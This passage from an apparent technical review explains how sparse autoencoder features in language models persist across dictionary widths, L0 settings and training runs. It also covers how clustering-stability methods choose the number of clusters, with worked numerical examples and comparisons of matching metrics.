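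Chance can't explain these matches. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a Gemini vector, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.7 is practically impossible even among 131,072 candidates.

The theory also predicts that common features persist more often than rare ones. Peng and colleagues found that, at widths of 16,384 and above, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one between 80% and 92% of the time. However, this could also be because SAEs are trained on more examples of common features and so learn them more consistently, whether or not those features are the model's own.

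As the number of k-means clusters grew, the clusters all became smaller. Wider SAEs kept a similar number of broad features and added a longer tail of narrow ones. Peng and colleagues point out that part of this difference is arithmetic. K-means assigns each text to exactly one cluster, so adding clusters must reduce their average size, whereas an SAE can use a broad feature and a narrow one on the same text.

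Another prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts share the features that are common in both collections. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 features on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across pairs of collections. For comparison, they computed principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the data vary along them. At most 15% of the components matched, and the median was 1%.

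This is an easy baseline for the SAEs to beat. When the data vary about equally along two components, a small change in the data can rotate both, so individual components often fail to match even if they span the same space. The range for SAEs also includes pairs in which one collection contains the other.

### A parent feature that vanishes and returns

The theory predicts that when feature splitting makes a broad parent feature disappear as the dictionary grows, the parent should return once there is room for it and all its narrow children, provided they are all true features. Peng and colleagues looked for this in three hierarchies: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single feature that best identified its members on half of the data, then scored it on the other half.

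At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. The largest dictionaries were also the best at recovering parents and children together. In the Gemini dictionaries, the feature for words starting with "a" did vanish and return. The table gives the share of words on which the best "a" feature was active, for four two-letter beginnings:

| Width | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
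|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the "a" words in place of the "a" feature, and each of their directions contained some of the "a" direction. At a width of 131,072, the "a" feature again covered nearly all of the "a" words, alongside the narrower features.

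Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three true features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with one entry for the family learns a blend that is active on both animals. With two entries, it learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so no single entry is active on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

The third entry helps only if strengths vary. If every strength is always 1, the two combined entries already reproduce both animals perfectly, with one active feature instead of two. But if an input has "pet" at 1 and "dog" at 2, the closest "pet + dog" can get is 1.5 of each, for a squared error of 0.5. Separate entries reproduce the input exactly but use two of the k places. The parent should therefore return only if the dictionary has both a spare entry and a spare place.

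Varying strengths may also explain why this theory is more optimistic than the work on absorption. Absorption makes "pet" inactive on dogs by putting its direction inside the "dog" entry. When "dog" is stronger than "pet", this adds too much "pet", and the SAE can't subtract the excess because activations are never negative. Peng and colleagues allow a child to be stronger than its parent, which rules out this kind of absorption in their theorem for hierarchies. A "dog" entry can still contain a negative amount of "pet" if the "pet" entry is more active to compensate. The theorem therefore guarantees that each feature is active on the right inputs, but not that its direction is correct.

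### Why width and L0 belong together

In these experiments, k, the limit on active features, rose with width, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. The parent could have returned because more features could be active, rather than because the dictionary had more entries. Peng and colleagues checked this by training narrower dictionaries with k = 128, and the dip disappeared. They conclude that setting k too low may be the main cause of splitting. They skipped some widths in this check, including 2,048, so they could have missed a dip over a narrow range of widths.

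Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show why a low L0 produces blends. They trained SAEs of the right width on artificial data with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, it mixed features that tended to occur together and reached a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also restricted to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Training therefore favors mixed features over the true ones when L0 is too low. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many features were still correct.

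Sparsity pressure can merge features however many entries are available. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider c related child features that are active together, with a charge λ for each feature used. Representing every child costs cλ. Using one shared family direction costs λ, plus an error of α² for each child, where α measures how far the children differ from the shared direction. The shared direction is cheaper when

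λ > α²c/(c − 1)

Width doesn't appear in this formula, so adding entries would not undo the merger if λ stayed above this value.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a suitable L0 for a real model by measuring the average absolute cosine between all pairs of feature directions. Mixed features that share a component point in similar directions, so the average should be low when there is little mixing. In the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it suggested an L0 of around 200, where the features were also best at detecting labelled concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the exact best one, because for one Gemma layer it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0.

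The best L0 also depends on the width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 entries for the 50 true features, the appropriate L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, and some mixing remained. A narrow dictionary has no entries for many of the features present in an input, so fewer entries should be active at once. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that raising k from 32 to 128 at a width of 4,096 reduced the share of persistent features from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron.

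A fair comparison of widths therefore needs several values of L0 at each width. Leask and colleagues increased the width of their GPT-2 dictionaries 128-fold while L0 stayed between 35 and 44, so some of the composite features in the wider dictionaries may come from a low L0. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment at a higher L0 would test this.

### How much a match proves

A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two features the same. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and two directions that are each 46 degrees from a third can be at right angles to each other. A feature could therefore count as persistent even if its matches in two wider dictionaries were unrelated to each other. An equal blend of two features can also have a cosine just above 0.7 with each of them, so "pet + dog" could count as a match for the pure "dog" feature in a wider dictionary.

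Matching features by direction can also miss a change in what they detect. At a width of 2,048, the best "a" feature still pointed almost entirely along the "a" direction of the largest dictionary, although it missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Comparing activations avoids this problem. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.7 between activations, 60% of the Gemini features and 66% of the Nemotron features at a width of 4,096 were persistent. These figures are better evidence for the theory than the 73% and 69% based on directions.

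The hierarchy scores have a different weakness, which is that they can rise just because a wider dictionary offers more candidates for the best feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that even untrained SAEs match human concepts better as they grow, in tests on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Once the untrained SAEs' scores were subtracted, scores on a set of bird photographs peaked at 512 features or fewer for two types of SAE and at 2,048 for TopK. The same correction would show how much of the improvement in the hierarchies comes from having more features to choose from. The larger choice is unlikely to explain the result for the "a" feature, whose score fell before it rose.

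It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond text embeddings. The hidden layers of a chat model represent single tokens instead of whole passages, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing such layers next. Leask and colleagues found their composites in a hidden layer of GPT-2, so both groups could be right about the models they studied.

Finally, the theorems assume that every vector is an exact sparse sum. Some concepts don't seem to fit this assumption. For example, the embeddings of the days of the year form a ring. Peng and colleagues answer that twelve month-related features can reproduce the ring through their activations alone. This shows that the theory can accommodate such shapes, but it is not a strong test because they picked the features by inspection.

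### A growing list with no correct length

If the theory holds, no width below M is uniquely correct. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 131,072 features can both be accurate, though the smaller one leaves out more features. The choice of width depends on how rare the features of interest are. If prevalence falls as 1/i², guaranteeing features ten times further down the prevalence ranking requires a dictionary a hundred times as wide, although the simulations suggest that a much smaller increase may be enough in practice.

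The theory also doesn't show that wider is always better. Its uniqueness theorem doesn't cover dictionaries with more than M entries and K active features, whose spare entries could be blends. Since M is unknown, a researcher can't tell from the width alone whether a dictionary has more than M entries.

Clustering usually involves looking for a number of groups beyond which any more would be artificial. The atomic theory predicts no such number for features below M, so a search for a single best width could fail even if most of the features were real. It would make more sense to identify the reliable features in a given dictionary, which the theory predicts are the common ones, provided that L0 suits the width.

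## How does stability choose the number of clusters?

Because the error alone isn't enough to choose K, analysts often judge values of K by how reproducible the groups are. If the data contain three distinct groups, clustering slightly different samples into three should give almost the same groups each time. With five clusters, the algorithm has to split real groups, and it may split different ones in each run.

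The survey *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains that stability is appealing because it doesn't require defining a good clustering first, as most other ways of scoring K do. It leaves that definition to the clustering algorithm and measures only whether the result can be repeated. Researchers can also retrain an SAE and compare the results, so the same approach might work for choosing its width.

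### The procedure

Most published versions follow the same outline. For each K from 2 up to some maximum, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Make several altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding a little noise to every point.
2. Cluster each copy into K groups.
3. Align the labels of each pair of clusterings, because group 1 in one run may be group 2 in another.
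4. Measure how much each aligned pair disagrees.
5. Average the disagreements over all pairs.
6. Divide the average by the value that data without clusters would give.

In the simplest version, the analyst then picks the K with the lowest result.

The average in step 5 is an estimate of the algorithm's instability:

Instab(K, n) = E[d(C, C′)]

Here C and C′ are clusterings into K groups of two independent samples of n points, d is the distance between the clusterings, and E is the average over all the samples one could draw. A convenient choice for d is the minimal matching distance, which combines steps 3 and 4:

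d(C, C′) = min_π (1/n) Σₓ 1[C(x) ≠ π(C′(x))]

The sum counts the points x that have different labels in the two clusterings, after a relabelling π of the second one. The minimum uses the relabelling with the fewest differences. There are more than 3.6 million ways to relabel ten clusters, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. If the two samples contain different points, the analyst can compare the clusterings on the points in both samples. With k-means, the analyst can also extend a clustering to new points by assigning each to the nearest centre.

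Large alterations in step 1 can destroy the groups, while very small ones make every K look stable. Von Luxburg knows of no general way to find the right size.

Step 6 is needed because two clusterings can disagree on a larger share of the points when K is larger. With two groups, they can't disagree on more than half of the points, because swapping the labels would then give a better match. With K groups the limit is 1 − 1/K, or 90% for ten groups. Instability tends to rise with K even for evenly scattered points, so the raw scores are biased towards small K. Some analysts correct for this by running the procedure on artificial data without clusters, others by shuffling the labels. In von Luxburg's experience the correction often makes no difference, but nobody had compared the options thoroughly at the time.

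### An example with three groups

Take 300 points on a line, in three tight groups of 100 centred at 0, 3 and 10.

With K = 2, k-means has to merge two of the three groups. Merging the groups at 0 and 3 gives a squared error of about 450, because 200 points each lie 1.5 from their shared centre. Merging the groups at 3 and 10 gives 2,450. Even a run that starts by merging 3 and 10 ends up merging 0 and 3, because the centres are then at 0 and 6.5, and the points at 3 are closer to 0. Every run ends with the same two clusters, so K = 2 is perfectly stable even though the data has three groups.

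With K = 3 and a sensible start, each group gets its own centre and the result is again the same every time. But if two of the three initial centres lie in the group at 10, they stay there, and the third has to cover both of the other groups. Analysts usually avoid this by spreading out the initial centres or keeping the best of several runs.

With K = 4, one group has to be split between two centres. Suppose one run halves the group at 0 and another halves the group at 3. The best relabelling matches each whole group with one of its halves in the other run. This leaves 50 points unmatched in each of the two groups, so the runs disagree on 100 of the 300 points, or a third. If the group that gets split is random, it differs between two runs two-thirds of the time. If each group is also always halved in the same place, the average disagreement is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22.

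| K | Clusters found | Instability | Divided by 1 − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 3 together, 10 alone | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | One for each group | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | One group halved at random | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Stability rules out 4 but can't separate 2 from 3, and normalising the scores doesn't help.

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, explain the tie by dividing a clustering's mistakes into two kinds. It can join points from different groups, which happens less as K grows, or separate points from the same group, which happens more. The best K would keep the total low. But the true groups are unknown, so the analyst has to substitute a second clustering, which gives a poor estimate of the number of wrongly joined points when K is too small. In the example, both runs with K = 2 wrongly join the same 10,000 pairs of points, so comparing them reveals no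 mistakes.

### Three published versions

In *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon (2002) break the tie by choosing the largest stable K, which is 3 in the example. For each K, they draw 100 pairs of overlapping subsamples, cluster each subsample, and compare the two clusterings in each pair on the points they share. They compare clusterings by counting pairs of points, so they don't need to match cluster labels. One of their measures, the Jaccard similarity, is the number of pairs of points that share a cluster in both clusterings, divided by the number that share a cluster in at least one.

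Ben-Hur and colleagues also look at the whole distribution of similarities, because in several practical cases they found that the average was not enough. With K = 4 in the example, the Jaccard similarity is 1 when both runs halve the same group and about 0.66 when they don't. The average, 0.78, doesn't show that the runs are switching between solutions. They therefore look for the K after which the similarities are no longer concentrated near 1 and spread out. On a mixture of four round clouds of points, the similarities were close to 1 for two, three and four clusters and spread widely for five. On uniformly scattered points there was no such change, which correctly suggested that there were no clusters.

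They also tested the method on the activity of 208 yeast genes from five functional classes. It gave five clusters, the correct number, so they counted it as a success in their comparison with other methods. However, the clusters did not match the classes, because two classes had merged and one cluster contained a single gene.

Choosing the largest stable K works only if every K above the true number of clusters is unstable. Suppose the group at 10 is twice as wide as the other two. Halving it then removes four times as much error as halving either of the others, so a well-run k-means will halve it every time. That makes K = 4 stable, and the rule picks 4 instead of 3.

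Lange, Braun and colleagues (2002), in *Stability-Based Model Selection*, split the data into two halves that share no points, since shared points can make the clusterings look more stable than they are. They cluster both halves, train a classifier on the first half's cluster labels, and use it to label the second half. They then align these labels with the second half's own clustering and measure the disagreement. Dividing this by the disagreement for random labels gives the score for that number of clusters, K, and they choose the K with the lowest score. In *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions* (2004), Lange, Roth and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a classification risk, the expected error rate when one clustering is used to predict another.

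The classifier has to suit the clustering algorithm. For k-means, Lange and colleagues assign each new point to the nearest centre. On gene-activity data from 72 leukaemia samples, their method chose three clusters, and the clustering agreed with the three known types of leukaemia for 66 of the samples. It also chose three clusters on artificial data made of three clouds of points. Two clusters scored fairly well there too, because k-means could reliably merge the two smaller clouds. This is a milder form of the tie in the example.

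Tibshirani and Walther also divide the data into a training half and a test half, but they score each cluster separately. They cluster both halves into K groups, then take every pair of points in a test cluster and check whether the training centres put the pair together. The prediction strength is the score of the worst cluster:

ps(K) = min over test clusters (share of pairs that the training centres keep together)

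The method averages prediction strength over several random divisions of the data and chooses the largest K whose average is above a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. In the example, K = 2 and K = 3 both score 1. With K = 4, the training centres halve a group that the test clustering left whole two-thirds of the time. When this happens, only about half of that group's pairs stay together, so the score is about 0.5. Otherwise it is about 1. The average is therefore about 0.67, which is below the threshold, so the method chooses K = 3.

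In Tibshirani and Walther's simulations, prediction strength with k-means gave the right number of clusters for at least 49 of 50 data sets in five of the eight scenarios. These included data with no clusters and data with three clusters in 1,000 dimensions. With two long, thin clusters, it succeeded 27 times. With four overlapping clusters, it succeeded only once and usually gave a single cluster, but no other method succeeded more than 13 times.

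They also proved that the method finds the right number, given enough data, for balls of equal size whose centres are at least two diameters apart. The prediction strength then approaches 1 at the true K and is at most about 2/3 for larger K. This case is favourable because the balls are equal, so the algorithm is no more likely to split one than another.

### An ideal algorithm is almost always stable

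A wide group can make the wrong K stable, and a larger sample doesn't necessarily fix this. Von Luxburg reports a 2006 proof by Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál for an ideal version of k-means, which always finds the solution with the lowest possible error. If that solution is unique, the instability goes to zero as the sample grows, whether or not K is correct. If several solutions are equally good, the instability stays above zero.

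A large sample looks much like the distribution it came from. If a single set of centres is best for the whole distribution, the best centres for any large sample will be close to it, and two samples will give nearly the same clusters. If several sets are equally good, small random differences between samples determine which set fits each sample best, so two samples can give different clusters.

Stability here has little to do with the number of groups. If the third group in the example moves from 10 to 6, the centres are at 0, 3 and 6, and merging the first two groups is exactly as good as merging the last two. K = 2 is now unstable, with an average disagreement of 1/6, although there are still three groups. The instability comes from the symmetry. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so for most real data the ideal algorithm would be stable at every K, given enough points, an interpretation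 von Luxburg calls "distressing".

Shamir and Tishby replied in a series of papers, also described by von Luxburg, that the speed at which the instability goes to zero still depends on K. When the best solution is unique, the instability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves it. Multiplying by √n cancels this and leaves a limit that differs between values of K:

√n · Instab(K, n) → sum over boundaries of ∫ (V / ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖) p(x) dx

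The integral runs along the boundary between clusters i and j, whose centres are cᵢ and cⱼ. The density of points near the boundary is p(x), and V measures how much the boundary moves under random sampling. When the boundary moves slightly, the points close to it change clusters, so a boundary through a crowded region causes more disagreement than one through a gap. The distance between the centres matters because the boundary shifts more easily when they are close together.

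In the example with a wide group at 10, the boundaries for K = 2 and K = 3 run through empty space, so this limit is zero for both. With K = 4, one boundary cuts through the middle of the wide group, so the limit is positive. Rescaling therefore restores the evidence against K = 4 but does not distinguish K = 2 from K = 3. Von Luxburg likewise concludes that, when clusters are well separated, the ideal algorithm tends to be unstable if K is too large and stable if K is correct or too small.

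Reaching this limit can also take a lot of data. Von Luxburg notes that for any sample size, one can construct a distribution for which that size is too small. Stable clusterings can have boundaries in crowded regions if the centres move only parallel to the boundary from one sample to another, though she considers such cases artificial.

### Why local optima help

In practice, k-means often gets stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no single step of the algorithm can improve even though a better one exists. This can help in choosing K, although it is usually a drawback.

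If the clusters are well separated and each contains at least one initial centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they started. With the correct K, each cluster has one centre and every run gives the same result. If there is one centre too many, some cluster gets two, and which one depends on the random start. The runs then end in different local optima, even if one has a slightly lower error than the others.

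In *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) proved this for two bell-shaped clusters on a line. They assumed unlimited data, so that only the initial centres could cause differences between runs. With K = 2, the algorithm almost always ends with one centre near each cluster's mean. With K = 3, it splits the first cluster in about half of the runs and the second in the other half. In their worked cases, the smaller cluster holds 20% of the data, and the means are 7 standard deviations apart for K = 2 and 14.5 for K = 3. Clusters in real data often overlap far more.

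The argument also depends on how the analyst picks the initial centres, because choosing K points at random often leaves some cluster without an initial centre. The method that Bubeck and colleagues analyse starts with more than K centres, runs one step of k-means, and discards the centres with few points assigned to them. It then picks K of the rest, each as far as possible from those already chosen.

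When K is too small, some clusters have no centre and the centres move between clusters, so the proof does not cover this case. Von Luxburg gives an example with three round clusters and K = 2. Nearly every run merged the same two clusters when all three were the same size, but different runs merged different pairs when one cluster held 60% of the points. The analyst could not infer from either result that there are three clusters.

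Instability therefore has two sources, which von Luxburg calls jittering (small shifts in one solution's boundaries) and jumping (switches between different local optima). She suspects that jumping usually matters more, since two local optima tend to differ more than two slightly shifted versions of the same one. In the example with K = 4, a jump changes the labels of a third of the points, while jittering affects only those near the middle of one group.

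SAE runs that differ only in seed use the same data, so differences between them are closer to jumping. The results on real k-means are therefore the more relevant part of the theory, but they rely on centres staying inside separate clusters, and SAE features don't form separate clusters. Von Luxburg leaves open whether stability can be shown to work for algorithms very different from k-means.

Making an algorithm more consistent can also remove useful evidence. An analyst who keeps only the best of many runs will see fewer jumps, and K may look better than it is. Consensus clustering, which combines several runs into one result, benefits from runs that differ. *Homogeneity of Cluster Ensembles* (Jain, 2016) notes that this may conflict with the search for stability.

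### Looking for stable splits inside clusters

*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) adds a second test to detect values of K that are too small. It defines a good clustering as one that is stable as a whole but has no cluster that can itself be split stably. With K = 2 in the example, the cluster that contains the groups at 0 and 3 fails this test, because dividing it always gives the same two groups.

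To measure the first part, they add noise to the data several times, cluster each noisy copy, and average the similarity to the clustering of the original data. For the second part, they treat each cluster as a separate data set and repeat the procedure on it with several numbers of subclusters. They average these scores over the clusters, giving larger clusters more weight, and subtract the result:

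score(K) = stability of the clustering − average stability of splits within its clusters

The similarity measure is the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of points that are together in both clusterings or apart in both, and corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose, to keep the example simple, that the analyst only tries splitting each cluster in two. Let u be the stability of halving a single group. It should be well below 1, because the cut goes through the middle of the group and noise moves many points across it. With K = 2, two-thirds of the points lie in a cluster with a perfectly stable split, and one-third in a cluster without one:

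score(2) = 1 − (2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · u) = (1 − u)/3

score(3) = 1 − u

For any u below 1, three clusters score three times as high as two. If u is 0.4, for example, two clusters score 0.2 and three score 0.6. A single cluster scores 0 because the whole data set has a perfectly stable split. Four clusters score lower than three because the clustering as a whole is less stable and there is little to gain within the clusters.

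The noise has to be strong enough to disturb a cut through a single group, but not so strong that it merges the groups at 0 and 3. Mourer and colleagues avoid choosing a single noise level by raising the noise gradually until one cluster has the best score. They then use either the highest or the average score over those noise levels.

They prefer noise to subsampling because they expect jumping to be rare when analysts choose initial centres well and keep the best of many runs. Jittering is then the main evidence that K is too large, and subsampling produces very little jittering in a large data set. In their example with two elongated clusters, the methods of Ben-Hur and Lange, which both use subsampling, chose four or six clusters, whereas the new method chose two. They disagree with von Luxburg about whether jumping or jittering matters more, mostly because they assume people run k-means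 differently, and both can be right for the setting they assume.

Mourer and colleagues compared the methods on 73 artificial data sets, using the clustering algorithms k-means, Ward clustering and Gaussian mixtures. Ward clustering builds clusters by repeatedly merging smaller ones, and Gaussian mixtures fit a bell-shaped cloud to each cluster. The table shows how often each method found the true number of clusters. The two indices compare distances within and between clusters and don't measure stability.

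| Method | k-means | Ward | Gaussian mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-cluster criterion, best version | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| Within-cluster criterion, worst version | 48 | 49 | 43 |
| Wemmert-Gancarski index | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Silhouette index | 46 | 45 | 45 |
| Lange's method | 45 | 51 | 48 |
| Ben-Hur's method | 20 | 31 | 28 |

The new criterion clearly improves on Ben-Hur's method. With k-means, its lead over Lange's method and the two indices was not statistically significant, partly because the better methods tended to succeed and fail on the same data sets. The Wemmert-Gancarski index did about as well without reclustering any noisy copies, so the results support this way of measuring stability more strongly than they support measuring stability at all. Unlike most of its rivals, the new criterion can report a single cluster, and it correctly did so on all five data sets without structure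 that Mourer and colleagues tried.

Counting how often a method picks the true number of clusters can be misleading, as with the yeast genes. One of the 73 data sets has one large cluster and three small ones, but k-means with K = 4 splits the large one, and its clusters match the true groups worse than those for K = 2, 3 or 5. Both older stability methods chose 4, which counted as correct, while the new criterion chose 3, which gave the best match.

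The benchmark was also fairly easy. Mourer and colleagues selected data sets on which the algorithms could find good clusters, and they had trouble finding real data like this. They included seven real data sets but had to process most of them first, for example by compressing images of handwritten digits to two dimensions. The k-means versions of their criterion each found the true number of clusters on three to five of these seven data sets.

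### When there are many clusters

All these examples have few clusters, and some of the methods become much less sensitive as the number grows. Suppose the data have G well-separated groups of equal size and the analyst asks for G + 1 clusters. As before, each run halves one group at random. Two runs halve different groups with probability 1 − 1/G, and they then disagree on 1/G of the points, so the average disagreement is (1 − 1/G)/G. Prediction strength is about 1/2 if the runs halve different groups and 1 if they halve the same one.

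| True groups | Average disagreement with one cluster too many | Average prediction strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Tibshirani and Walther argue that in Ben-Hur's method, the similarity stays close enough to 1 with more than nine groups for the analyst to choose too many. Prediction strength doesn't have this weakness because it depends on the worst cluster. But that also means one badly reproduced cluster among a thousand is enough to reject a value of K.

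Von Luxburg warns that the theory applies to around 10 clusters, not to 100. With many clusters, a single misplaced boundary has little effect on the total, and the initial centres are more likely to miss some clusters even when K is correct. She also considers it "pretty useless" to ask whether a data set has 100 clusters or 105. Mourer and colleagues advise against using their own criterion when K is large compared with the number of points, because small changes to the data can then produce very different clusters.

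SAE dictionaries are far beyond this range. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, 94% of the features matched. These dictionaries would score highly on an average over features, but would fail on a minimum because of the other 6%. Tibshirani and Walther also define a prediction strength for each point, which is the share of the other points in its cluster that the training centres also group with it. Researchers can similarly score each feature in a dictionary.

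## How can stability be measured for features that overlap?

The stability scores for clusterings require each data point to have exactly one label. An SAE with an L0 of 64 describes each token with about 64 features at different strengths, so there is no single label to compare. Counting the pairs of points that share a cluster doesn't work either, because two tokens that share 20 of their 64 features can't be classed as simply in the same cluster or in different ones.

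Researchers therefore usually compare the dictionaries themselves. They look in the other run for a counterpart to each feature, typically by the cosine between directions, and summarise how close the counterparts are. Clustering scores weight each data point equally, so large clusters dominate, whereas a dictionary score weights each feature equally, whether it is active on one token in a million or on every tenth token.

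### Scoring one pair of dictionaries

Suppose two runs on three-dimensional activations produce dictionaries A and B:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1)

b₁ = (1, 0, 0), b₂ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), b₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

All six directions have length 1, and the cosines between them are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

B contains a₁ twice, once exactly and once approximately. It has a rough version of a₃ and nothing close to a₂.

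An early measure is mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which goes back to *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), a report on SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. It takes the best cosine for each feature and averages them:

MMCS(A → B) = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) = (1 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.80

Starting from B instead gives (1 + 0.96 + 0.8)/3 = 0.92. This is higher because a₁ can be the best match for both b₁ and b₂, and the absence of a₂ from B does not lower the score.

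One-to-one matching prevents this double use. The Hungarian algorithm, which analysts also use to align cluster labels, finds the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Here it pairs a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃, for an average of (1 + 0.28 + 0.8)/3 = 0.69. It pairs a₂ with b₂ even though a₂ is closer to b₃ than to b₂, because pairing b₃ with a₃ produces a higher total.

Pairing is therefore weak evidence that two features are similar. Ghosh and colleagues note that this also holds when encoder weights and decoder directions are matched separately. A feature can get the same partner in both matchings without being very similar to it, so a strict test also needs a minimum cosine.

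Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a standard score based on one-to-one matching, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/m) max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

The maximum is over all one-to-one pairings π. With several runs, the score is the average over every pair of runs. In the example, the score is 0.69, the same as before, because no cosine is negative.

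Because PW-MCC uses absolute values, it counts opposite directions as the same feature. This makes sense for methods whose coefficients can be negative, but SAE activations can't be negative. If b₃ pointed the other way, it could only subtract what a₃ adds. PW-MCC would still be 0.69, but without absolute values the score would fall to 0.16.

The remaining common measure is the share of features with a match above a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7:

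| Measure | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Share with any match of at least 0.7 | 67% | 100% |
| One-to-one average (PW-MCC) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Share with a one-to-one match of at least 0.7 | 67% | 67% |

The same average similarity can correspond to very different shares of features that pass the threshold. An average of 0.69 could mean that every feature has a counterpart with similarity 0.69, so none passes, or that most features have an exact counterpart and the rest have none. A researcher who wants to reuse individual features needs to know which of these is the case.

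Shared best matches seem to matter little when comparing real dictionaries of the same width. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced best matches with one-to-one matches, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%. Shared matches matter more between dictionaries of different widths, because separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the larger dictionary could all have the same weekday feature in the smaller one as their best match.

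One-to-one matching is also difficult when dictionaries differ in width, because it has to leave out some features of the wider one. Song and colleagues simulated 80 true features and trained SAEs with 160 entries. The average cosine was 0.95 between the true features and their matched entries, but 0.77 between entries matched across runs. The comparison across runs includes the 80 surplus entries, which the comparison with the true features ignores.

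One-to-one matching is also slow. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by eight. A single comparison at 65,536 features took Song and colleagues a few hours on a multi-core processor. The time needed to find each feature's best match grows only with the square of the width.

### Scoring one feature over many runs

A single pair of runs doesn't show whether a feature that failed to reappear would have done so under another seed. The reappearance probability measures this directly. With one run as the anchor and N others for comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues estimate it for each anchor feature as

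p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a feature whose cosine with aᵢ is at least 0.7) / N

Suppose A is the anchor, B is one of four other runs, and the best cosines are:

| | B | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Reappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 4/4 |
| a₂ | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1/4 |
| a₃ | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 3/4 |

The average is 67%, the same as the share of A's features with a match in B. Three features that each reappear two-thirds of the time would give this average, and so would two that always reappear and one that never does. Only the scores for individual features distinguish these cases.

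Real dictionaries come closest to the last description. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2, which gave 95 comparisons for each anchor. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but relatively few features had a value near that. Many returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

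Separating stable features from fairly stable ones takes many runs. A feature that reappears 90% of the time has a 59% chance of returning in all five of five new runs and so looking perfectly stable. With 95 comparisons, it would reach the 0.95 cut-off only about 3% of the time.

### Same direction, different activations

All of these measures compare directions, but researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) argues that scores based on cosines conflate a feature's direction with its activation. A feature's activation depends on its encoder weights and offset and, in a TopK SAE, on which other features are in the dictionary.

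In the example, a₁ and b₁ have exactly the same direction. Suppose both SAEs use their directions as encoder weights, have no offsets, and keep only the highest-scoring feature for each input. On the input (3, 1, 0), A's scores are 3, 1 and 0, so a₁ is active. B's scores are 3, 3.16 and 0.6, so b₂ is active and b₁ is not. b₂, a near-copy of b₁, scores higher than b₁ whenever the second entry of such an input is more than a seventh of the first. Two features can therefore match perfectly in direction and still behave very differently.

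If two true features always occur together, one run may learn a direction for one of them, and another run may learn a blend of both. These two entries could be active on exactly the same inputs, although their cosine similarity might be only 0.71.

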